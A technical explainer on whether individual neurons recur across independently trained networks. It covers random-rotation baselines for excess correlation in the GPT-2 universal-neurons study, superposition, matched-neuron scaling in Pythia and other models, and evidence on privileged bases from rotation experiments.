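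*On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) proves that these conditions are also necessary. It also describes what happens if the vectors are nearly perpendicular but differ in length. For a single token with activation vector v, r·v is normal with variance |v|² over all random weights r. Tokens with long vectors contribute widely spread values, and tokens with short vectors contribute values close to zero. The distribution of one rotated unit over all tokens is therefore a mixture of wide and narrow normal distributions, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

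Very sparse layers are one of their examples. If each of 4,096 independent neurons is active on 1% of tokens, about 41 are active at a time, give or take 6. Vector lengths then vary little, and the rotated units are close to normally distributed. If each neuron is active on only 0.01% of tokens, no neuron is active on about two thirds of tokens. Each rotated unit has a single value across those tokens, so its distribution is far from normal.

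A sparse neuron can correlate more strongly with a rotated unit if the unit's activations have heavier tails. Suppose that a layer is inactive on 90% of tokens and that a rotated unit is normally distributed on the other 10%, with mean 0 and variance 10, so that its overall variance is 1. An on/off neuron active on 1% of all tokens correlates most with this unit when it is on for the tokens where the unit is highest, which are a tenth of those where the layer is active. The correlation is then 0.56, more than double the earlier figure. A few tokens with enormous activations, such as the marker that opens each passage, would have a similar effect if a study included them.

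The other condition, that vectors be nearly perpendicular, fails if a few components carry much of the variance, because rotated units then partly resemble those components. If the largest component is sparse, a sparse neuron that matches it can have a very high baseline.

Work on quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, provides some evidence on language models. Extreme values make quantization harder, so researchers rotate activations to remove them. *NestQuant* (2025) describes the rotated entries as much more Gaussian. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in LLaMA-2 7B, for the inputs of layers that read from the residual stream. The kurtosis was above 200 in many layers before rotation and about 3 in all of them after a random rotation.

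This is encouraging but doesn't settle the question for MLP neurons. LLaMA models normalize the residual stream before each layer, which gives all token vectors about the same length, so one of the two conditions holds almost automatically. MLP activations are not normalized this way, and the number of active neurons can vary a lot between tokens. A universality study can test this directly by computing the kurtosis of each rotated unit over tokens, especially for the units that are best matches.

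### Choices in constructing the baseline

#### A Gaussian or an exactly orthogonal matrix

Gurnee and colleagues used a Gaussian matrix with independent entries, whereas Khosla and Williams drew exact rotations uniformly at random. The two methods are equivalent for a single rotated unit, because a row of either matrix points in a uniformly random direction. The rows differ in length, but length doesn't affect correlation.

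Rows of an orthogonal matrix are exactly perpendicular, while *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) shows that Gaussian rows are almost perpendicular with high probability when the dimension is large. With 4,096 weights per row, the cosine of the angle between two Gaussian rows has a standard deviation of 0.016. In a layer with evenly spread variance, the squared correlations of one neuron with all the units of an exact rotation cannot add up to more than 1, so one very high correlation limits the others. A Gaussian matrix satisfies this limit only on average. The difference should hardly affect the maximum correlation over thousands of units.

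A Gaussian matrix only approximately rotates the layer as a whole. After rescaling, it changes the length of a typical vector by about 1%, but a square Gaussian matrix also shrinks a few directions almost to nothing. To check that the geometry is intact, one can compute a rotation-invariant similarity measure on the same rotated activations, but the matrix should then be exactly orthogonal.

#### Raw or standardized activations

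Standardizing each neuron in the comparison layer before mixing can make a much larger difference. It changes how much each neuron contributes to a mixture, but it doesn't affect the best match among actual neurons, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

In a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons where 41 (1%) have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1, the 41 supply about half of the total variance. If a neuron in network A is a perfect copy of a high-variance neuron, its rotated baseline is about 0.44. The baseline for a copy of a low-variance neuron is about 0.05. If the experimenter standardizes the layer before rotating it, both baselines are 0.07, and the excess for the high-variance copy rises from 0.56 to 0.93 with no change in the networks.

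Both versions are valid. Without standardization, the rotated units are arbitrary axes of the layer's actual geometry, in which neurons with large activations get more weight. Standardization stretches this geometry, so the neurons are compared with arbitrary axes of the stretched space. It also gives a neuron that barely varies as much weight as any other, which may be a problem if its small variations are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues define their baseline directly on the activations and mention no standardization, so their baselines are probably higher for neurons that match high-variance ones.

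#### Before or after the nonlinearity

The GPT-2 study rotated activations after GELU. Khosla and Williams rotated the filter weights of the first layer in their AlexNet illustration, which is equivalent to rotating that layer's values before the nonlinearity.

In GPT-2-medium, the 4,096 values that enter the nonlinearity of an MLP layer are linear functions of 1,024 inputs, so they vary in at most 1,024 directions, while their GELU outputs can vary in up to 4,096. If the variance were spread evenly, a neuron lying wholly in the smaller space would have a baseline of about 0.14 instead of 0.07. However, a real neuron's output is not a linear function of the inputs, so part of it lies outside that space, which lowers the baseline. The net effect depends on the layer.

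One can also rotate before the nonlinearity and then apply it to the rotated values. This produces random neurons instead of random axes. They have the same inputs as the actual neurons but arbitrary weights, and their outputs are skewed. For the on/off neuron that is active on 1% of tokens, the limit rises from 0.27 to 0.39 if the random neurons apply ReLU to normal inputs with mean zero. The excess over this baseline excludes some of the similarity that comes from using the same nonlinearity, so it tests more specifically whether training favours particular neurons. Rotating after the nonlinearity is better for testing whether the neurons' axes differ from other directions in the space of their activations.

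#### One layer at a time or all together

A rotation can mix the neurons within each layer or across the whole network. Suppose a neuron lies wholly in one layer that has 100 directions of equal variance, and 23 other layers with the same total variance are uncorrelated with it. Rotating that layer separately gives a baseline of about 0.35, the highest correlation in 4,096 draws. If one rotation mixes all 24 layers, most of each rotated unit's variance is unrelated to the neuron. The standard deviation of the correlations then falls by a factor of √24, and the baseline is about 0.09.

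The excess would look much larger in the second case because each actual neuron belongs to one layer, which would give it an advantage over the mixtures even if the axes within every layer were arbitrary. Rotating layers separately, as in the GPT-2 study, avoids this.

#### Signed or absolute correlations

Taking the highest absolute correlation instead of the highest signed one affects the baseline much like doubling the number of random draws. With 98,304 draws, the highest value is about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean instead of 4.4. In the example with 100 directions, the baseline rises from 0.42 to 0.43.

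For actual neurons, the effect depends on how common mirror images are, and GELU makes close mirror images unlikely. Either way, an experimenter should use the same rule for both searches.

All these choices assume a full, random change of axes. Partial rotations, which turn the axes only part of the way, and rotations fitted to align two networks measure something different. Even with every choice fixed, the highest correlation varies by about 0.3 standard deviations from one random matrix to the next, or about 0.02 in the example with 100 directions. Averaging over repeated draws would reduce this variation.

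## Why so few neurons pass the threshold

A neuron can miss the threshold of 0.5 for either of two reasons, which the published pass rates don't separate. It may have no close match among the neurons of the other models, which makes it specific to its own network, at least as a single unit. Or arbitrary axes of those models may resemble it so closely that the rotated baseline is high. Such a neuron may still have an excellent match in another model, but subtracting the baseline leaves too little excess correlation to pass.

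### The ceiling on the excess

A neuron's excess can't exceed 1 minus its rotated baseline, so a neuron with a baseline of 0.5 or more can't pass, even if its matches in the other networks are perfect. With a baseline of 0.4, its best matches have to correlate with it at more than 0.9 on average, which is high for neurons in networks with different seeds. With a baseline of 0.2, the average has to exceed 0.7.

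Gurnee and colleagues show 20 neurons in GPT-2-small that track a token's position and pass the threshold, although such neurons seemed likely to have high baselines. Because these 20 pass, their baselines must be below 0.5, and the other models must contain neurons that match them much better than arbitrary axes do. We don't know how many other position neurons failed because of a high baseline.

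### How much two neurons must share

The other kind of failure, a weak best match, is easiest to understand with two neurons in different networks that respond to the same feature f. Everything else that affects them is unrelated:

x = √s·f + √(1 − s)·u

y = √s·f + √(1 − s)·v

Here f, u and v are independent and have variance 1, so s is the share of each neuron's variance that comes from f. The neurons x and y also have variance 1, so their correlation equals their covariance, which is √s·√s = s. With a baseline of 0.2, s must be above 0.7 for them to pass. Two neurons that each get 60% of their variance from the same feature would have an excess correlation of only 0.4 and fail.

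If the shares differ, with s in one neuron and t in the other, the correlation is √(st). The table applies this formula to invented neurons that respond equally strongly to each of their features. The features are independent, and the baseline is 0.2 throughout.

| Neuron in network A | Closest neuron in network B | Correlation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat faces | cat faces | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| cat faces, cars | cat faces, cars | 1.00 | 0.80 |
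| cat faces, cars | cat faces | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| cat faces, cars | cat faces, stripes | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| cat faces, cars, legs | cat faces, stripes, text | 0.33 | 0.13 |

A neuron that responds to two unrelated features can pass the threshold if a neuron in the other network responds to both, or barely pass if one there responds to only one of them. It fails if the neurons in both networks combine the shared feature with different ones.

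Superposition makes such mixing hard to avoid. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. If the features are independent and equally variable, each axis carries 2.5 times the variance of one feature. A feature can contribute no more than its own variance to an axis, so it accounts for at most 1/2.5, or 40%, of the axis's variance. However, a network doesn't have to spread its features this evenly. Elhage and colleagues found that both single-feature and multi-feature neurons can form, so a few neurons can have a large s while most have a small one.

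A small share of neurons passing the threshold doesn't prove superposition, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, illustrates this with a 45-degree rotation like the one in the two-neuron example, which produces mixed neurons even though each feature could have its own neuron. Weak matches can come from superposition, an arbitrary choice of axes, or both, and a single correlation isn't enough to tell which.

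### What universal neurons have in common

Gurnee and colleagues compared each universal neuron in the language models GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-small and Pythia-160M with all the neurons in its layer. Universal neurons typically have a large negative input bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs, which helps explain why they are rarely active. Their inputs to GELU also have high skew (asymmetry) and high kurtosis, whereas those of the other neurons usually have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution.

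Universal neurons also have large weights. These models were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so large weights should persist only where they improve predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. By contrast, neurons that are active on a very large share of tokens have a low excess correlation. Almost all of them have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and they occur mostly in the first quarter of the network. Gurnee and colleagues list this pattern among the results they do not fully understand.

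To find out what universal neurons respond to, the researchers inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of a neuron's variance the label explains. For a yes/no feature, this is the share s from the example above. They describe these families:

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they occur |
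|---|---|---|
| Unigram | one particular word or piece of a word | mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet (a type of unigram neuron) | a single letter and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it | found for 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous token | the token just before the current one, such as a comma | most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | how far into the passage the token is | mostly layers 0 to 2 |
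| Syntax | negation, plurals, verb forms | throughout the network |
| Semantic | topics and contexts, such as places in Canada or text that is not in English | no location given |

Unigram neurons are the most common. In later layers, almost all universal neurons are more notable for their effect on the prediction, which is to raise or lower the probability of a related set of next tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050.

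Most of these families respond to features that any model of English text needs to track, and many of these features are easy to detect in the input. That fits the shared-variance example, because a neuron that depends almost entirely on one word has an s close to 1. But the list also reflects a selection effect, because tests for letters and digits are easy to write, whereas the researchers had only rough labels for topics. They note that this leaves many interpretable neurons uncategorized.

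#### Near-duplicates

Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons for the marker that opens a passage. They suggest several possible reasons, including weight decay, which penalizes very large weights in one neuron more than smaller weights spread over several. When they compared the neurons' weights, they found very few exact duplicates. They took this as evidence for two other explanations: the neurons may agree on a common feature but differ on rarer ones, or they may compute the same feature with independent errors that partly cancel out.

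Because some neurons are near-duplicates, the 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2-medium probably represent far fewer than 1,253 distinct features. Near-duplicates can also raise the rotated baseline. Suppose a comparison layer has 4,096 neurons of equal variance that are uncorrelated, except that ten are copies of the same neuron. A random mixture includes that neuron's signal ten times, so the best of 4,096 rotated units correlates with it at about 0.18, compared with 0.06 without the duplicates. Ten copies are far too few to make a neuron fail the threshold, but a much larger group within one layer could be enough.

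### Sparse neurons and the effect of subtraction

The traits of universal neurons could partly result from the method, because rarely active neurons often have low baselines, as the previous section showed.

Subtracting the random-rotation baseline can only lower a neuron's score, so every universal neuron's best matches must average more than 0.5 before the subtraction. The subtraction may have removed frequently active neurons with equally good matches but higher baselines.

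There is also a reason to expect weaker matches for the other neurons, whatever their baselines. Suppose a share s of the variance in a neuron's input to GELU comes from an on/off feature that is present on 1% of tokens, and the rest is normally distributed. The kurtosis is then 3 + 95s²:

- s = 0.7 gives a kurtosis of about 50
- s = 0.3 gives about 12
- s = 0.1 gives about 4

Therefore, if a neuron has a kurtosis near 3, probably no single feature this rare accounts for even a tenth of its variance. The neuron looks like a mixture of many things, as we would expect of one without a counterpart. But this argument only works for rare features. A neuron could get most of its variance from a common or smoothly varying feature and still look normally distributed, and this type of neuron could have a high baseline. Any frequently active neurons that were unfairly excluded are most likely of this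 type.

The raw best-match correlations would help settle this. If sparse neurons also have much better matches before the subtraction, the difference between them and other neurons is real.

### Pass rates in three models

The pass rate in GPT-2-small is more than three times that in GPT-2-medium, which led Gurnee and colleagues to suggest that larger models might have fewer universal neurons. They left the question open because they had not tested larger models. They also noted that other researchers had found fewer neurons with good plain-language explanations in larger models.

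Pythia-160M makes this suggestion harder to accept. It has the same number and width of layers as GPT-2-small, but its pass rate is close to that of GPT-2-medium.

| | GPT-2-small | GPT-2-medium | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 4.16% | 1.23% (1.27% from the count) | 1.26% |
| Universal neurons | about 1,530 | 1,253 | about 460 |
| All neurons | 36,864 | 98,304 | 36,864 |
| Layers | 12 | 24 | 12 |
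| Neurons per layer | 3,072 | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| Training data | OpenWebText | OpenWebText | the Pile |
| Dropout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Position encoding | absolute | absolute | rotary |
| Maximum passage length | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit |

Size cannot explain the gap between GPT-2-small and Pythia-160M, so some other difference between the models must matter at least as much. Any of the differences in the lower half of the table could contribute. Dropout sets random values to zero during training, which might encourage redundant neurons, and GPT-2-small has more neurons with similar weights than the other two models. Absolute position encoding gives the network a vector for each position at its input, whereas rotary encoding works inside the attention layers, which may leave less for position neurons to detect. The comparison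 text also came from the Pile, which was used to train Pythia but not the GPT-2 models.

None of these differences explains the gap between the two GPT-2 models, which were trained with the same data, dropout and position encoding. Comparing these two models is the better test of the effect of size, but it covers only two sizes, and GPT-2-small is the outlier of the three models.

A modest shift in excess correlation can also produce a large difference in pass rates. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports pass rates for GPT-2-small at three thresholds, using 5 million tokens and scoring each comparison model separately. After 300,000 training steps, 11.33% of neurons had an excess above 0.4, 5.71% above 0.5 and 2.41% above 0.6. If weaker best matches or higher baselines lowered every neuron's excess by 0.1, the pass rate at 0.5 would drop from 5.71% to 2.41%, so a threefold difference is less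 dramatic than it sounds.

Differences in training length are a less likely cause. In the same study, the pass rate at 0.5 was already 4.74% after 100,000 steps.

### Matching neurons in larger models

More evidence on size comes from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which does not use excess correlation. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues looked for shared neurons in eight vision models, including image classifiers and image generators. They ran the models on the same generated images and calculated the Pearson correlation between units across all images and all positions in them. Two units counted as a match, or "best buddies", if each was among the other's five most correlated units. The researchers then kept the units of an image generator that had a best buddy in every classifier, and grouped near-duplicates. For a typical set of models and images, this left about 50 shared concepts, such as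 object parts, contours and colours.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a stricter matching criterion to language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Two neurons in different models matched only if each was the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model. The researchers used about 10 million tokens from the Pile. Because different families tokenize text differently, they divided the text only where both models have a token boundary and averaged each neuron's activations within each piece. This removed an obstacle that had limited Gurnee and colleagues to comparisons within one family.

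The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. The exponents were in the same range for vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. Larger models therefore have more matched neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total.

Most of these comparisons were between families, where data and training methods also differ. The closest parallel to the GPT-2 study is a set of comparisons between two Pythia seeds of the same size, all with the same training data and number of tokens:

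| Pythia model | All neurons | Matched neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The fitted exponent is 0.68, so a model with ten times as many neurons would have about 4.8 times as many matches. The counts were nearly stable after about 25,000 of the 143,000 training steps, further evidence that training length does not explain why so few neurons pass.

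This supports half of the suggestion by Gurnee and colleagues, because the proportion of shared neurons falls with size within a family but the number rises. In the GPT-2 models, the number of universal neurons fell from about 1,530 to 1,253, and the proportion fell by about 70%. Between the Pythia models with the same neuron counts as the GPT-2 models, the proportion fell by only 38%. Either the excess correlation falls faster with size than mutual matching does, or GPT-2-small has unusually many universal neurons for reasons other than its size. Pythia-160M's much lower pass rate supports the second explanation.

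#### The missing rotated baseline

Neither Rosetta study compares its matches with those from a rotated network. Dravid and colleagues used two other controls in 2026. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with network size. When they shuffled one trained model's activations so that the two models' tokens no longer corresponded, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

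These controls make it very unlikely that the matches come from the architecture or from searching a large pool. But shuffling also destroys the geometry that two trained models share, which a rotation would keep. A rotated model could still produce many mutual matches, because the rule sets no minimum correlation. Two neurons that correlate at 0.3 count as a match if neither has a better partner. If the correlations between two sets of N neurons were independent random numbers, about N/2 neurons in each set would have a mutual match. The count after shuffling is much lower, probably because groups of correlated neurons in each model have the same best partners. We can't infer from that count how many matches a rotated model would give.

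The mutual rule sets no minimum correlation, which helps explain why 8.6% of neurons in Pythia-160M have a match although only 1.26% pass the excess threshold. However, the mutual rule is stricter in another way, because if several near-duplicates in one model have the same best match in the other, at most one of them can be matched.

Dravid and colleagues subtracted no baseline, so their results help with the earlier question about sparse neurons. They measured the kurtosis of neurons' inputs to the nonlinearity in Pythia models and in OpenCLIP, a family of vision models. Matched neurons had higher kurtosis, which rose with model size, while the kurtosis of unmatched neurons stayed flat or fell slightly. Since subtraction could not have favoured sparse neurons here, their tendency to recur is probably real, although subtracting a baseline could still exaggerate it.

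#### How isolated features produce matches

Dravid and colleagues also propose a model to explain the falling share. In it, a network has more features than neurons, and a feature's value is proportional to r^(−β), where r is the feature's rank and β is greater than 1. A feature's isolation score q is the variance it contributes to the neuron most dedicated to it, divided by that neuron's variance from everything else. In the notation of the shared-variance example, s = q/(1 + q).

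The model treats training as a division of limited capacity:

1. Isolating feature r is worth its value times log(1 + q), so the first improvements help most.
2. The isolation scores of all features together can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of neurons, N.
3. The best division gives q = (r₀/r)^β − 1 to features up to a cut-off rank r₀, and zero to the rest. Features with zero isolation are still present, but the network spreads them over many neurons.
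4. The cut-off r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β), which is slower than N.

For a match, the feature must dominate its neuron in both networks. If each network mixes in the remaining features at random, the mixtures are almost uncorrelated, and the correlation between the two neurons is

ρ = 1 / √((1 + 1/q)(1 + 1/q′))

where q and q′ are the feature's isolation scores in the two networks. This is the same as √(st) above. For two networks of equal size, substituting the solution for q reduces the formula to 1 − (r/r₀)^β. The next table uses β = 1.5 and a cut-off of 1,000 in the smaller networks. With ten times as many neurons, the cut-off rises to about 4,600.

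| Rank of the feature | Correlation, smaller networks | Correlation, larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 900 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| 3,000 | no dedicated neuron | 0.47 |

With a rotated baseline of 0.2, features would pass the excess threshold up to about rank 450 in the smaller networks and rank 2,060 in the larger ones. The larger networks would then have 4.6 times as many universal neurons but ten times as many neurons in total, so the pass rate would roughly halve.

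The theory also implies that matched neurons should respond more cleanly to one feature as models grow, while the others remain mixed. Several measurements support this. In larger language models, the effects of matched neurons on the next token were more concentrated on small sets of tokens. In OpenCLIP, a language model examined the 20 images that most activated each neuron. As model size increased, it found a single common feature more often for matched neurons and less often for unmatched ones. Matched neurons in larger Pythia models were also more likely to respond to code and mathematics. One in Pythia-6.9B picked out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and completeness) of 0.98. An unmatched neuron chosen for its response to JavaScript scored 0.09.

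This account of why few neurons recur is plausible, but the evidence for its details is indirect. The observed exponents imply a β between about 1.4 and 2, but nobody has measured β independently in these models. The researchers' simulations reproduce the predicted exponents, but they build in the predicted isolation scores. They therefore test the matching method and the algebra, not whether real networks divide their capacity this way.

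### Whether neurons are the wrong unit

The low pass rate partly supports the remark in Gurnee and colleagues' preprint that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. An explanation of a typical neuron is unlikely to apply to a single neuron in another model, although many neurons that fail the threshold may have partial counterparts.

Few neurons can pass the threshold even when the networks have learned the same features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) points out that two networks can contain identical features but mix them differently across their neurons. The paper derives how much this lowers several standard similarity measures, including centered kernel alignment. Superposition can therefore obscure shared features even when the measure is unaffected by rotations.

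Suppose a feature supplies a tenth of the variance of each of 100 neurons in both networks, and the rest of each neuron's variance is independent. Any two of these neurons, one from each network, correlate at only 0.1. But if we add up the 100 neurons in each network, the independent parts largely cancel, and the two sums correlate at 0.92. The feature can therefore be read accurately from either network, even though no single neuron comes close to passing the threshold.

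Researchers can look for such features with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, autoencoders recovered the hidden features and restored the agreement between networks. *SharedSAE* (2026) compared the residual streams of four language models, where we have less reason to expect matching axes than among neurons. The best match for a single dimension had a median absolute correlation of only 0.14, but a linear map from one model's whole residual stream to another's explained an average of 61% of the variance.

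Learned features are not perfectly reproducible either. *SharedSAE* reports an average best-match correlation of 0.77 between the features of two autoencoders trained from different seeds on the same model. This disagreement comes entirely from the autoencoders, so a comparison of two models through separately trained autoencoders would include it as well as any real difference between the models.

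If each network spreads the same features over different neurons, that is a good reason to look for what networks share in their features instead of their neurons. The reply therefore supports the preprint's conclusion, but it undermines the broader inference that networks have little in common because few of their neurons match. For the few percent of neurons that do pass the threshold, the single neuron may still be a good unit to study.

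## What an excess shows about privileged bases

A positive excess correlation is evidence about how the neurons of two networks are related, but it is easy to read more into it. Arguments for studying single neurons often run three claims together:

| Claim | Meaning | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The network's own operations single out the neuron axes | Change one network's axes and see whether it still works |
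| Convergence | Independently trained networks settle on the same axes | Compare matches among another network's neurons with matches among its rotated units |
| Interpretability | The axes correspond to things a person would recognise | Score neurons and random directions against known concepts |

De Varda and colleagues point out that researchers can assess convergence without any notion of meaning, but assessing interpretability requires comparing the axes with something outside the network. Elhage and colleagues connect interpretability to whether a basis is privileged. They usually reserve the word "neuron" for an axis of a privileged basis, because in any other basis there is no reason to expect an axis to differ from any other direction.

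### What a positive excess rules out

A large excess correlation is evidence of convergence. If network B's axes were arbitrary, searching its neurons would give about the same best match as searching the rotated units. In the earlier example of a layer with 100 equal directions, the best match varied by only about 0.02 from one random matrix to the next, so luck is a poor explanation for even a single neuron with an excess of 0.5. The low pass rates in GPT-2 limit how much of the network can be said to converge, but they are no reason to doubt that some of it does.

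A small excess is harder to interpret. With a rotation after GELU, as in the GPT-2 study, even two networks with unrelated axes could have a slightly positive excess, because their actual neurons are skewed in the same way and the rotated units are not.

A positive excess is indirect evidence of a privileged basis. If a network has no elementwise nonlinearity, starts with normally distributed weights and is trained with plain gradient descent, nothing in the setup depends on the choice of axes. Training is then exactly as likely to produce any rotated version of a layer as the layer itself, so the expected excess is zero. A reliably positive excess therefore means that something broke this symmetry, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be the nonlinearity, the initial weights or an optimizer that scales each weight's update separately.

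For MLP layers, this inference adds little, since the architecture already makes clear that GELU acts on each neuron separately, though not whether this affects what a network learns. Bird (2025) tested that effect in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* by changing the directions along which the nonlinearity acts. One small autoencoder, trained to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits, had 24 neurons in its middle layer. Bird applied the nonlinearity along 48 chosen directions, most of which did not coincide with the neuron axes. The training setup avoided other choices that might favour particular axes, such as regularization and normalization.

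Bird rotated a cone of about 26 degrees through the plane of two chosen directions and measured the share of activation vectors inside it at each angle. The share rose and fell as the cone passed the chosen directions in the trained network, but stayed very low in the untrained one. The trained network's activations had clustered around the directions of the nonlinearity, and Bird found no alignment with the ordinary neuron axes when the nonlinearity acted along other directions. This is much more direct evidence of a privileged basis than an excess correlation, although it comes from small autoencoders.

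### Zero excess with a privileged basis

In the earlier example, network C's axes are at 45 degrees to network A's, although ReLU privileges the axes of both. If we ignore the signs of correlations, each neuron in A has a correlation of 0.71 with its best match in C. The average over all rotations of C is 0.90, so the excess is −0.19.

In a layer with thousands of neurons, one arbitrary set of axes is rarely much better or worse than another, so the excess would be close to zero instead of clearly negative. A study that finds no excess has found no convergence between those networks, but this doesn't show that the neurons are arbitrary within each network.

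Brown and colleagues found evidence of this combination in image classifiers, because they tested privilege and convergence separately. For privilege, they took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tried to make it work with different axes:

1. Multiply the values that enter the first layer's nonlinearity by a random rotation, and freeze that layer.
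2. Retrain all the later layers on the same data.
3. Do the same to the second layer, then the third, and so on through the network.

Even after retraining, the rotations substantially reduced accuracy, about as much as freezing the same layers at random weights did. Rotating a single layer also raised the error, more so in deeper layers. A rotation preserves all the information that enters the nonlinearity, so the damage must come from ReLU acting on the wrong directions. The rotation has to come before ReLU for this test to work, because a linear next layer could absorb the inverse of a rotation applied after ReLU.

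To test convergence, Brown and colleagues paired each neuron in a layer with a unique partner in another network, choosing the pairs that maximize the total covariance. They averaged this score over layers. In ResNet20, an image classifier with 20 layers, the score stayed almost constant when they made the layers up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, the score was lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones.

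Both findings can be true because a network may need a good set of axes even if many such sets exist. Later layers depend on the particular features that ReLU extracts along the neuron axes. A random rotation is very unlikely to produce useful features, but two training runs can find different sets that work equally well.

A further experiment suggests that early layers influence which set a network ends up with. The researchers copied the first blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest from a different seed. Sharing just two blocks significantly raised the match between neurons in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

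The same paper weakens another common argument for convergence. Researchers had found that reordering the neurons of two wide networks and averaging their weights loses little accuracy, which suggests that the neurons correspond. But Brown and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy also shrinks with width without reordering, even when they average a trained network with a random one. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise better, so averaging makes their neurons look more alike than they are.

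### Why two baselines can disagree

An untrained network and a rotated one provide different baselines, so the comparison with untrained networks is a weaker argument against convergence than it may seem. The neurons of an untrained network are random draws from a fixed distribution. As the layer gets wider, these draws cover the possible neurons more densely, so a neuron in one untrained network is likely to have a close neighbour in another. Brown and colleagues note that the randomness disappears at infinite width.

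Training also changes a layer's geometry, which affects how well arbitrary axes match. The invented example below uses the earlier baselines for the best of 4,096 rotated units. It assumes that variance is spread evenly over 20 directions in the untrained layers and 100 in the trained ones.

| | Best match among neurons | Rotated baseline | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two untrained networks | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
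| Two trained networks | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Training lowers the match by 0.21 relative to the untrained baseline, so the networks appear to have diverged. But the trained networks' axes match more closely than chance would predict when the baseline is rotated. Both comparisons are correct. The untrained baseline shows how training changes the overall similarity of matched neurons, including any similarity due to geometry. The rotated baseline is better for measuring convergence because it holds the geometry of the trained networks fixed and changes only the axes.

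Brown and colleagues did not rotate the networks in their matching experiment, so their result does not show whether the trained pairs had a positive excess. Khosla and Williams, who also used ResNet20 classifiers from different seeds, did compare against rotated networks and reached the opposite conclusion about convergence.

### Turning the axes gradually

Khosla and Williams measured how the match changed as they rotated one network's axes from the native basis towards a random one. They needed a score that works for layers of different sizes and a way to rotate a layer partway.

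The usual best-match score tends to make large layers look similar to everything, which becomes a serious flaw when one network is much larger than the other. For example, suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, and a third network, Z, has six neurons that are copies of all the neurons in X and Y. The average best match is 1 from X to Z and 1 from Y to Z, so X and Y both look identical to Z although they are unrelated to each other.

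Soft matching prevents this by limiting each neuron's weight. Each neuron in X has a weight of 1/3, which is split among the neurons in Z, and each neuron in Z can receive only 1/6 in total. The score is the largest sum of weight times correlation that these limits allow. Each neuron in X can give 1/6 to its copy, and the other 1/6 must go to neurons it doesn't correlate with. The total is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, because only half of Z resembles X. When two layers have the same number of neurons, soft matching gives the average correlation for the best one-to-one pairing.

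For the partial rotation, they draw a random rotation Q and compute its fractional power:

Q^α = exp(α · log Q)

Here exp and log are the matrix exponential and logarithm. Any rotation consists of turns in separate planes, each by its own angle, and Q^α turns each plane by a fraction α of that angle. The axes go from native at α = 0 to fully random at α = 1.

We can calculate how quickly this should destroy a match. In a large layer, the angles of a random rotation are spread evenly between −180 and 180 degrees. If the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between a neuron and its version after a fraction α of the rotation is the average of cos(αθ) over these angles θ, which equals sin(πα)/(πα).

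| Fraction of the rotation, α | Correlation with the original neuron |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.00 |

If the other network contains a perfect copy of the neuron, the neuron's match with that copy should follow this curve. The best match would level off near the rotated baseline instead of reaching zero, because some other unit will correlate with the neuron by chance. If the axes are arbitrary, the match should stay flat on average.

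Khosla and Williams found a gradual decline for all the pairs they compared:

- ResNet20 networks from different seeds
- ResNet20 and VGG16, which have different architectures
- networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten

For pairs that differed only in seed, the decline appeared in both early and late layers. This is good evidence that vision networks converge, and it shows that convergence does not require identical architectures or training data. But the curves describe whole layers, so a modest decline could come from a few neurons with excellent counterparts or from many whose matches are slightly better than chance. Measuring excess correlation for individual neurons, as in the GPT-2 study, can distinguish these cases.

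*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) later extended the comparison to brains. The axes were consistent between individual people or animals, between convolutional networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. In brain recordings, an axis can be a small volume of tissue whose response combines many cells, so agreement between axes does not necessarily mean agreement between single cells. The paper also found that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and generalize better under biologically realistic constraints.

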